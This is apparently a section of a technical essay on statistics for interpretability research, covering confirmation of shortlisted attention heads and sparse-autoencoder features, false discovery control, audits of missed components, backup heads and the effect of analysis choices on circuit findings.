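A follow-up planned from uncorrected scores is too small for a whole shortlist, just as it is for a single head. Confirming 20 of the 25 real heads (80%) at a 10% target takes about 160 fresh pairs. Planning from the uncorrected scores would give 82 pairs, enough to confirm only about 11 of them. Shrinking the scores before planning the follow-up, or planning for the smallest effect worth finding, avoids most of this shortfall.

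The second stage also has a cutoff, which brings back some of the exaggeration. The average effect on fresh prompts is 0.20, the correct value, across all 25 real heads on the shortlist, but 0.27 across the 14 that pass the second test. A researcher who wants accurate effect sizes for the confirmed heads can measure them on a third set of prompts, or use enough fresh pairs in the second stage that nearly every real head passes. With 400 fresh pairs, the exaggeration is about 0.001.

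A small second stage is also weak evidence against the heads that fail it. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argues that genome-wide findings will be very difficult to replicate even in powerful, well-designed studies. With 100 fresh pairs, 11 of the 32 or so heads that fail in the example are real, so the researcher should describe all the failed heads as unconfirmed. To show that a head's effect is below some minimum, such as 0.1, the study needs an upper confidence bound below that minimum. For a head with no effect, the one-sided 95% upper bound averages 0.16 with 100 pairs. With 1,000 pairs it averages 0.05 and falls below 0.1 about 94% of the time. Testing the whole shortlist on 1,000 pairs takes 47,000 runs, which is less than a minute at the earlier examples' rate of 1,000 runs a second.

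### Requiring evidence from both stages

A joint analysis tests the null hypothesis that a component has no effect in either data set, while a test on the fresh data alone covers only that data set. To claim replication, the researcher has to reject the broader null hypothesis that the effect is missing from at least one of the two.

For a single component, claiming replication only when both studies reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, with effects in the same direction, keeps the chance of a false claim at or below 5%. With many components, controlling the errors in each study separately is not enough, as Bogomolov and Heller (2012) point out in *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary study of high dimension*. Suppose 90 heads matter only for questions about cities and 90 others only for arithmetic. A study of each task reports 100 heads, ten of which are false leads,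 so both studies meet a 10% target. In the worst case, the ten false leads in each list are real discoveries in the other, and the lists share 20 heads, none of which matters for both tasks.

Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini (2013), in *Deciding whether follow-up studies have replicated findings*, solve this with the r-value, the lowest false discovery rate at which a finding would count as replicated. Let m be the number of components screened, R₁ the number followed up, and p₁ and p₂ a component's p-values in the two studies. For a target q, the method finds the largest r for which r components satisfy both

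p₁ ≤ r · c₁q / m and p₂ ≤ r · c₂q / R₁.

It declares those r components replicated. These are Benjamini–Hochberg limits applied to both studies at once, with the first study corrected for everything it screened and the second only for what it followed up. The constant c₂ divides the allowance for errors between the studies and is usually 0.5. The other constant is

c₁ = (1 − c₂) / (1 − f(1 − c₂q)),

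where f is a cautious guess at the share of components that have no effect in either study. The guarantee fails if f is higher than the true share. A researcher who prefers not to guess can set f to 0, which makes c₁ equal to 0.5.

Heller and colleagues applied the method to a kidney disease study that screened 444,882 variants and followed up 61. With f at 0.8 and a target of 5%, c₁ is about 2.3. For seven variants to count as replicated, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0000018 in the first study and 0.0029 in the second, and seven met both limits. With f at 0, only five had r-values below 0.05.

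The r-value can rank findings differently from a joint analysis. In a study of type 2 diabetes with two rounds of follow-up, one variant had the third-smallest combined p-value of the 11 that reached the last round, about 10⁻⁹. Its r-value for replication between the two follow-up rounds was 0.149, because its p-value in the first was relatively large, at 0.0098. The variant with the next-smallest combined p-value had a lower r-value, 0.044.

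Interpretability researchers don't need r-values if the fresh prompts come from the same source as the screening prompts. A head's true mean effect is then the same in both sets, so requiring separate evidence from each wastes data. In the example with 1,000 heads, a 10% target and f at 0.8, each head on a list of five replicated heads would have to score at least 0.31 on the screening prompts and 0.26 on the fresh ones. On average, only two of the 50 heads with real effects would meet both thresholds. The r-value is useful when the second stage deliberately changes something, such as the wording or the task, and a head might have an effect in only one setting.

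### What counts as fresh

*Diverse convergent evidence in the genetic analysis of complex disease* distinguishes replication, which repeats the analysis on a new sample from the original population, from validation, which uses a different population. In interpretability, the confirmation stage can differ from the screening stage in several ways, and each supports a different claim.

| What is new | What success rules out | What could still be true |
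|---|---|---|
| Names or cities in the same template | Luck in the choice of names or cities | The component matters only for this wording |
| Templates | Dependence on the original wording | The component matters only for this task |
| Task or source of text | Dependence on the original task | The feature exists only in this autoencoder |
| Autoencoder, trained again | An accident of one training run | The finding is specific to this model |
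| Model | An accident of one model | Other models lack the component |

It makes sense to start with the smallest change, such as new names in the original template. If a researcher skips this step and a head fails on new templates, they can't tell whether the original result was luck or the head responds only to the original wording. The NCI-NHGRI group similarly recommended that the first replication attempt use a comparable population, and warned that a failure in a different population does not necessarily invalidate the original finding.

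### A thousand fillings of one template

As the earlier example of ten templates showed, filling the same templates with more names or cities adds little evidence about wording in general. In that example, 9% of the variance in a head's effects came from differences between templates. If ρ is this share and a study has n prompts with m per template, the data are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. A thousand fillings of one template are therefore worth 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.09) = 11. Even with unlimited fillings, the value of one template could never exceed 1/0.09, or about 11. With the same thousand prompts spread over ten templates, the data are worth about 100 independent prompts, and with 100 templates of ten prompts each, about 550.

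Confirmation on new fillings of the same template can't detect this problem. Suppose the 950 ineffective heads have a mean effect of zero across all templates, but each head's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.3. A screen with 1,000 fillings of one template and a cutoff of 0.2 would pass about 241 of them. With 1,000 fresh fillings, about 224 of the 241 would reach the cutoff again. These heads do have an effect there, so the second stage correctly confirms them for that template. But on a new template, the average effect of the 241 would be zero, and only about 61 would reach the cutoff.

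The researcher should therefore divide templates rather than individual prompts between the two stages, so that all prompts made from one template go into the same stage. Because the template averages are the independent observations, a confirmation with only three or four templates has very little statistical power, however many prompts it contains.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Fresh prompts from the right mixture of templates can still mislead if the component behaves differently on different parts of the mixture. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an autoencoder feature that seemed important for the name task when its effect was averaged over all the prompts. The task has two versions. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name comes second in the opening clause, and in the other version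 it comes first. The feature's activations showed that it took part only in the version where the repeated name comes first.

In a steering example from the same post, the average probability of the intended answer rose smoothly as the researchers increased the strength of the steering vector, but steering had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of the examples. If the fresh prompts contain the same mixture, a second stage will reproduce the average and confirm the wrong description.

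The post recommends reporting the variance of the effects as well as their mean. This would help in extreme cases, but the variance may not reveal that a head has opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose a head has a mean effect of 0.6 on half of the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, which averages to 0.2. If the total variance is 1, the difference between the halves accounts for only 0.16 of it. A researcher who knew only the mean and variance could not distinguish this head from one with a mean effect of 0.2 on both halves.

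Comparing known subsets is more informative. Before the second stage, the researcher can list the versions of the task and require an effect in the same direction in each. Detecting an effect of 0.2 in one version as reliably as in the whole set takes as many prompts for that version as the whole set would otherwise need. The post warns against searching through many explanations for the variance after the fact, because some subset will usually look different by chance. The researcher needs another set of prompts to confirm any subset discovered on the fresh ones.

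### Features that do not recur

Attention heads are part of the model, so everyone who studies that model has the same heads. But sparse autoencoder training starts from random weights, so retraining with a different random seed may produce a dictionary that lacks the feature the first study confirmed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. An algorithm paired the features of the two autoencoders, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, to make the average cosine similarity as high as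 possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is demanding, because the best match among this many random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's activations would typically have a similarity of about 0.15.

By this definition, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time. Autoencoders with an older design, which penalises the total activation, overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of features active.

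Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of turning up in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features recur reliably and others almost never do, and a second training run can help a researcher tell which kind are on the shortlist.

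A clear explanation is a poor substitute for this check. One feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the second autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Features shared by more of the autoencoders had better explanations on average, but many found in only one were also easy to interpret.

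Good benchmark scores also don't show that features will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. But reconstruction accuracy and the accuracy of single-feature probes were close to the reference throughout. Comparisons between whole autoencoders are also sensitive to the random seed. Chanin trained four versions of one design with three seeds each, and on several standard benchmarks the best version was different for every seed.

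A feature that fails to recur in another autoencoder may still have the effect that the study measured, because steering along its direction changes the model's output by the same amount whether or not another autoencoder finds that direction. The failure does undermine the claim that the feature is one of the model's own units of computation, although the information may recur in another form. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, including some confined to a small shared subspace. The autoencoders recovered the confined features poorly as individual directions, but the subspace those directions spanned was much more similar across seeds than chance would predict. If a shortlisted feature has no match in a second autoencoder, the researcher can therefore test whether a small group of the second autoencoder's features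 spans its direction, and whether ablating that group has the predicted effect.

The researcher has to fix the rule for finding the partner or group before measuring any effects. The second autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, so picking the one with the most similar effect would be a new screen. A fixed rule is also needed for confirmation in another model, because head 6 of layer 9 there has no particular relation to the head with that number in the first model. To test the claim that models of this kind contain a head that copies the recipient's name, the researcher can repeat the whole screen in the second model, select a head by the rule that worked in the first, and test that head on prompts that the second screen did not use.

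## Checking what the screen missed

Suppose fresh prompts confirm all 25 real heads on the shortlist and rule out all 22 false leads. The screen still rejected another 25 heads with the same true effect of 0.2, and these account for half of the total real effect (50 × 0.2 = 10). The results on fresh prompts would be the same whether the screen had missed no real heads or 200, because the researcher measured only the 47 heads on the shortlist.

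Adding up the rejected heads' scores from the screen underestimates their total effect, giving about −2 on average when the true total is 5. Heads whose scores were raised by noise were more likely to pass the cutoff, so noise lowers the rejected heads' scores on average. Methods that fit a distribution to all the scores can estimate what the rejected heads contribute, but only if their assumptions hold. To check directly, the researcher has to patch some of the rejected heads.

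### Patching random subsets

Kramár and colleagues designed a diagnostic that puts an upper bound on the largest effect outside the top K components of a screen:

1. Draw a prompt pair, and put each component outside the top K into a subset with a small probability p, such as 1% or 3%.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in output.
3. After m runs, take the average change in the runs that patched a given component and subtract the average in the runs that did not. Do this for every component.

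If effects are additive, the other components contribute equally to both averages, apart from noise, so the difference D estimates the component's own effect. Every run gives some information about every component, including those left out of the subset.

The researcher wants to rule out a large effect, so the null hypothesis is that the component's mean effect is at least θ in size. With s as the standard error of D, the test statistic is

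t = (θ − |D|) / s,

and a large t rejects the null. The researcher does this for every component outside the top K and takes the largest p-value. This needs no correction for the number of tests. If some component really has an effect of θ, the combined test can miss it only if that component's own test does, which happens at most 5% of the time. The smallest θ that the test still rejects is the upper bound. It is roughly the highest value of |D| + 1.64s.

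For a single prompt pair with exactly additive effects, s² is the sum of the other components' squared effects, divided by m. The formula doesn't include p or the number of components. Suppose 100 of the remaining neurons have an effect of 0.1 each and the rest have none. The squared effects add up to 1, so 10,000 runs give an s of 0.01 and a bound of about 0.14, whether there are one million neurons or ten million.

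The saving in runs disappears for the 1,000 invented heads. Their effects vary so much between prompts that each head has an average squared effect of about 1, so the total for the rejects is about 953. Bringing s down to 0.1 would take roughly 95,000 runs, as many as patching every reject separately on 100 pairs.

Kramár and colleagues applied the diagnostic to components outside AtP\*'s top 1,024. On a single prompt pair, AtP\* had missed a component with a fairly large effect, and the bound settled near that effect reasonably early in the sampling. On a distribution of prompt pairs, AtP\* had missed no large effect, and the bound kept falling with more runs. The diagnostic also took far fewer runs in this case than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair.

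The bound can be too low if effects are not additive. When components interact in pairs, D is off by p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. Suppose a neuron has an effect of 0.2, but patching it together with any one of 1,000 other neurons changes the output by 0.005 less than the two separate effects combined. Its average D would be 0.15 with p at 1% and 0.05 with p at 3%. Running the diagnostic at two values of p would reveal this error. The test also assumes roughly normal, unskewed data, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap may be more reliable.

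For a distribution of prompts, the bound applies to a component's average effect. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that mattered for only one particular name, and averaging over many names hides them. The bound also doesn't show how many components the screen missed. In the example, a bound of 0.25 would be correct whether the screen had missed one real head or 25.

### Measuring a random sample of the rejects

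To estimate how many heads the screen missed, the researcher can draw 100 rejected heads at random and patch each one on enough fresh prompt pairs to make noise negligible. With 1,000 pairs per head, the standard error is 0.03, so a cutoff of 0.1 almost perfectly separates heads with an effect of 0.2 from heads with no effect.

If none of the 100 has a large effect, the largest plausible share x of such heads among the rejects satisfies

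(1 − x)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives x ≈ 3%. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the rejects have a large effect. In the example the true share is 2.6%. An audit of 100 would include two or three of the missed heads on average and none of them about 6% of the time.

Even three per cent of the 2.1 million features that OpenAI screened would be more than 60,000 features. A researcher would have to measure about a quarter of a dictionary that size to be 95% confident that fewer than ten large effects remain. Random audits are good at detecting common misses, while the subset diagnostic is better suited to detecting a few large ones.

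An audit is especially useful when the screen did not measure effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of why models agree with their users, describes a head that stood out when researchers ablated it, although none of six measures based on its attention pattern and output had flagged it. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the 324 heads of a model of gene activity by how well their attention matched known links between genes. Ablating the top-ranked heads made no difference to the model's predictions, but ablating 20 random heads lowered the accuracy score from about 0.704 to 0.697. The drop is small, but ablating only the top-ranked heads would have given no sign that any head mattered.

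Estimating the total of many small effects is harder. The natural estimate is the average effect in the sample multiplied by 953, the number of rejected heads. With 100 heads and 100 prompt pairs per head, this estimate averages 5, the true total, but its standard error is about 10. Nearly all of that error comes from the prompts. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about 900,000 runs, enough to measure every rejected head on about 950 prompt pairs.

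Patching all 953 rejected heads at once needs only one run per pair. If the heads' effects vary independently, 100 runs would estimate the joint effect with a standard error of about 3. But the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects only if patching one head doesn't change the effect of patching the others.

### Sampling more heavily near the cutoff

A missed head is more likely to have scored just below the cutoff than far below it. The researcher can sample the near misses more heavily and still get an unbiased total, provided every reject had a known chance of selection above zero. If component i had probability πᵢ of entering the sample and its measured effect is Xᵢ, the estimated total is the sum of

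Xᵢ / πᵢ

over the sampled components. A component with a true effect of μ enters with probability π and then adds μ/π on average, so its average contribution is μ.

Here is one such design for the example:

| Score in the screen | Rejected heads | Real heads among them | Sampled | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 146 | 17 | 50 | 2.9 |
| Below 0.1 | 807 | 8 | 50 | 16.1 |

This sample would contain about six of the missed heads, compared with two or three in a simple random sample of the same size. But the estimated total would be slightly less precise. With 100 pairs per head, its standard error rises from 10 to 12 because the weight of 16.1 also multiplies the measurement noise. Heavier sampling near the cutoff helps most when the aim is to find missed heads or when each measurement is nearly exact.

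Zhang and colleagues corrected attribution patching using a grouped pilot sample that gave every neuron the same chance of selection, so the sample needed no weighting. On Gemma-2-9B, a plain random sample worked about as well. Weighting can't correct a sample of components that the screen rejected and a researcher picked because they looked interesting, since their chances of selection are unknown.

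### Components that others cover for

Intervening on one component at a time can miss important components even when the measurements are exact. If one head takes over when another fails, patching either one alone may change little. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds similar compensation for individual heads in several models, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

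The best-studied case is the name task in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that ablating all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' separate effects.

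The subset diagnostic would not reveal such backups if the name movers were in the top K, because it leaves the top K intact. Including the name movers in the random subsets would hardly help, since with p at 3% all three would be in the same subset only once in 37,000 runs. Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, gradient and single-ablation effect.

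They solve this by measuring every other head's effect with the known heads intact and again with them ablated, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for AtP\* and 60% for single ablation. When they ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on ablating the right heads. A confirmed shortlist is a natural set to ablate. The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. The ranking agreed with direct measurements of compensation in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

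A head's measured effect can also depend on the direction of the patch. Reverse patching inserts one activation from the first prompt into a run on the partner and measures how much of the answer it restores. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared it with ordinary patching for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs from the name task. One name mover had the largest effect in the reverse direction, 2.58, but only 0.29 in the usual direction, where it ranked 12th. Four backup heads fell from ranks between 4 and 12 to ranks between 15 and 128.

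Reverse patching missed different heads from those missed in the usual direction. Nine heads that help the model notice the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 in the usual direction, but only one did in reverse, because restoring one of them has little effect while the heads it works with still have the wrong input. Patching in both directions finds more heads than either alone, but joint ablation is still needed. When the name movers were ablated together, one backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, while three of the four backups that had dropped in the ranking hardly changed.

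These interactions also complicate the shortcut of patching all the rejects together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the 118 heads outside the published circuit lowered the margin for the right name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was patched too. The rejects' total effect therefore depends on whether the shortlist is also patched, and a study that reports a total should state whether it was.

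Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is already active before any ablation. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. Some components pushed against the correct verdict in the intact model, and this opposition shrank roughly in proportion to how much the researchers weakened the signal from the main neurons. A screen that keeps only helpful components will discard such a component, but a screen for effects in either direction can find it. GPT-2 small has a similar head, whose effect went from −0.36 to +0.24 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues tested one task and preselected components whose outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth, so their results do not rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

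Results from ablating pairs of heads can also be misread. *Gotta Catch them all* describes several heads as interchangeable backups because ablating two together had only 16% to 28% of the summed effect of ablating each alone. But ablating two backups together should have a larger effect than that sum. A smaller effect fits heads that work in series, where ablating the second changes little once the first is gone.

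### Claims about all components

A claim such as "most features are interpretable" needs a random sample of features, because the top scorers on any measure are unlikely to be typical. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen features have a clear explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole dictionary that does is about 71% to 87%. No such interval can be calculated for the remaining features if the 100 were chosen for being the most active or most influential.

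The researcher also has to decide what "most" refers to. A sample that gives every feature an equal chance counts a feature active on a tenth of all text the same as one active on a millionth. To support a claim about most of what is active on ordinary text, the researcher should sample features in proportion to how often they are active. The result needs a baseline with either kind of sample, because work cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights.

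Calling a behaviour sparse is a claim about how much of the total effect a few components carry. Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. That is a large share for so few neurons, but nearly half of the effect lies elsewhere. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) ablated each of a model's 448 heads to see which ones made it rely on names. The ten strongest heads accounted for 29% of the summed positive effects, and the top twenty for 44%.

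Noise can distort such shares. In the 1,000-head example, the positive scores add up to about 48, although the true total is 10, because about half of the 950 ineffective heads score above zero by chance. The 47 heads on the shortlist account for only a quarter of that sum, so a behaviour that depends on 50 heads looks spread across hundreds. Selection has the opposite effect, because it exaggerates the top scores and so inflates the shortlist's share. To avoid both errors, the researcher can rank the heads on one set of prompts and measure the leading ones on another, then estimate the total from those measurements and a weighted random sample of the remaining heads, including any negative estimates.

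### Missing heritability

Geneticists faced a similar question about height. Its heritability, the share of variation within a population that comes from differences in inherited genes, is about 80%. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, the first three genome-wide studies found 54 locations in the genome that together explained only about 5% of the variation. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that a later study of more than 180,000 people raised the count to 180 locations and the share explained to just over 10%, with no single variant explaining more than 0.11%. Geneticists called the unexplained part of heritability "missing heritability".

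One way to investigate it was to use all the measured variants instead of only the top scorers. Researchers compared how similar pairs of distantly related people were across these variants with how similar they were in height. *Genome-wide association studies and genetic architecture of common human diseases* reports that, by this method, common variants together explained 45% of the variation in height, or 54% after a correction for causal variants that the measured ones tracked imperfectly. Much of the missing signal was in variants whose individual effects were too small to pass the significance threshold. A later study of 5.4 million people identified 12,111 associations that explained about 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry, according to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*. Rare variants may account for much of what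 remains.

The team that found the 180 locations had also estimated that finding every other common variant with effects of similar size would raise the explained share to only about 16%. That estimate left out the many variants with smaller effects than any the team had detected. A researcher who assumes that missed heads have effects similar to those of the confirmed ones could underestimate the missed heads' total effect in the same way.

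## Analysis choices made after seeing results

Researchers choose an output measure, an ablation method, a way of corrupting the prompt, a threshold, and the token position at which to intervene, and each choice can change which components score highest. Trying several combinations and keeping the clearest result is therefore another round of selection, which a correction for the number of components doesn't cover. Confirming a shortlist on fresh prompts and auditing the rejected components also rely on these choices staying fixed.

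Suppose the researcher scores the 1,000 heads in five ways whose errors are unrelated, and shortlists every head that reaches the cutoff of 0.2 at least once. Each ineffective head has five chances to pass, so the number of false leads rises from 22 to about 103. Nearly all of the 50 effective heads pass too, but false leads still grow from 47% to 68% of the shortlist.

Running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure separately on each analysis doesn't correct for choosing among analyses after seeing the results. If no head has any effect and the researcher can choose among five unrelated analyses, each with a 10% false discovery rate target, up to 41% of studies would have a shortlist to report, compared with at most 10% if the analysis were chosen in advance. Real analyses share prompts, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is usually smaller. The researcher can correct for 5,000 tests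 instead of 1,000, or repeat the choice among the five analyses in every round of the coin-flip test, but both corrections require a record of every analysis tried.

### Choices that change the ranking

Analyses can also disagree because they measure different things. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. One method swaps in different tokens, and the other adds random noise to the embeddings. When results were averaged over 300 prompts, the two methods picked out mostly different heads.

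Results also depend on the output measure. A model can decode greedily, always giving its most likely next token, or sample tokens according to their probabilities. *Ghost Heads Across Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes attention heads that strongly restore the correct greedy answer when patched but barely affect the full distribution of answers. Such heads appeared in three model families. In OLMo-3-7B, they were most prominent just after the training objective changed.

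This can happen when two answers are nearly tied. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31. A patch that raises the right answer's probability to 0.32 changes the greedy answer from wrong to right, but the right answer would appear only about two more times in 100 samples.

The result of ablating a sparse autoencoder feature can depend on the token position. A feature may be active at hundreds of positions, and researchers usually ablate it where its activation is highest. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this position depends on the autoencoder under test. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights, varying one training choice, so that each numbered feature could be compared across all six. On Gemma-2-2B, a feature's activation peaked at the same token in two autoencoders only 13.9% of the time, compared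 with 3.5% expected from choosing randomly among the positions where the feature was active.

When Noël measured each feature at its own autoencoder's top positions, 7.6% of the variance in effects appeared to come from differences between autoencoders on particular features. Measuring all six autoencoders at the same positions reduced this to 0.0%. On Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another rule for choosing the shared positions. These comparisons cover only the features that were active at a common position in all six autoencoders, which were 55% and 35% of features, respectively. Using more text made the mismatch in top positions worse because there were more positions to choose from. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement on the top token fell from 18.1% with 96 text sequences to 10.0% with 1,536.

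Noël also found that dividing each effect by the size of the edit reversed a conclusion. The rarest features of one autoencoder had 0.68 times the effect of features from a partly random control before this division, and 1.69 times the effect after it. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who ran both analyses could have published either result.

### 7,561 analyses of one task

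In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured the combined effect of such choices. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same description. In August 2026, before the main experiment, Mahale registered a grid of seven choices for finding the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small: the discovery objective, ablation method, corruption, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt variant and sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

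One discovery objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, the threshold rule selected no circuit. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement about which layers dominated and how many components took part.

Of all pairs of analyses, 73.2% gave different statements. Early layers dominated in 47.9% of the circuits and late layers in 43.6%, so a researcher could have found more than 3,000 analyses to support either answer. Holding the evaluation metric constant lowered the disagreement to 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice left it above 70%. Fixing the sample of prompts made almost no difference, although resampling prompts had changed many edges in the circuits that Méloux and colleagues studied.

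The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%, but much of the low overlap comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap is only 0.1%. Mahale's counts of circuits at each size imply that 47% of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, whichever edges they contained.

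Size also affects the comparison with random circuits. The table shows how often two circuits gave different statements.

| Pairs compared | Found circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size only | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Both with 10 edges | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| Both with 1,000 edges | 51.3% | 0% |
| Both with 10,000 edges | 0% | 0% |

When circuits of all sizes are pooled, the found circuits look less stable than random ones. Comparing only circuits of the same size reverses this, and Mahale considers that comparison fairer. The same-size comparison still averages over very different cases, since about 90% of its pairs have either 10 or 10,000 edges. Found circuits were more stable than random ones up to 200 edges, but less stable between 500 and 2,000. A random set of 1,000 edges touches every component in the model, so all such sets produce the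 same statement.

The grid also gives every combination equal weight, but researchers who agreed on a few standard settings would disagree less often. The results cover one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Disagreement between circuits matters less if they are interchangeable parts of one redundant mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues for this using a copying task in five Pythia models. When the researchers kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were, circuits for rare and common tokens contained different edges. But edges found for only one frequency group improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. In the largest model, 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three extractions for the same group, yet circuits from one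 extraction worked about equally well on the prompts of another.

These tests could have missed real differences, so the researchers also trained small networks to follow two separate rules. The same tests detected the difference in all six networks where direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components.

Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. Pairs of circuits in the grid agreed on 60.3% of examples, but unrelated successes and failures would have produced about 59.7% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

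κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) = 0.015.

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. Those circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time, so two of them would agree on 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The raw agreement is therefore not evidence against Mahale. The transfer tests are better evidence for a shared mechanism.

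Mahale's low kappa is not strong evidence for separate mechanisms either. At the size with the lowest accuracy, the circuits were right on only 51% of examples. Circuits that perform so poorly may not capture the model's mechanism, so we can learn little about it from their low agreement. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on a few failures, some of which the ablation method may have caused.

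Both studies could be right about what they tested. Repeated runs of one search algorithm may find interchangeable circuits, while a grid of different objectives, ablations and thresholds also produces some that are not interchangeable. Running the transfer tests on Mahale's most accurate circuits would check this more directly. Meanwhile, researchers can extract a circuit at least three times and keep the edges that recur in most runs, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* advises.

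### Stopping when the results look good

Researchers also choose when to stop collecting data. Suppose a head has no effect, and a researcher tests it after every 100 prompt pairs, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result. With up to ten tests, the chance of a false positive is about 19%. Testing all 950 ineffective heads this way would give about 183 false leads instead of 48. With no limit on the number of tests, every head would eventually give a significant result.

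A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, designed so that, with a stated probability, all of them contain the true value. So the researcher can check the results after every prompt and stop at any time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this idea to patching and other interventions.

For independent scores between 0 and 1, an interval that extends

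√(log(2/δ) / (2n))

on either side of the average of n scores misses the true mean with probability at most δ, where log is the natural logarithm. This holds for a single n fixed in advance. To cover every n, Asiaee gives each sample size its own smaller error allowance:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these allowances add up to δ. The probability that any of the intervals misses is therefore at most δ if each one extends

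bₙ = √(log(2/δₙ) / (2n))

on either side of the average.

With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 prompts, bₙ is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval at a fixed sample size. Because it allows early stopping, this simple version of the confidence sequence would need about 12,500 prompts to reach 0.030, roughly six times as many.

Asiaee's second version is usually much narrower. For each candidate value m of the true mean, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each new score Yₜ will be above or below m. After n scores, the gambler has

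Kₙ(m) = [1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)] × … × [1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)],

where each stake λₜ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The interval consists of the values of m for which the gambler has less than 20 units. When the scores vary little, the gambler quickly makes money against wrong values of m, so the interval shrinks faster.

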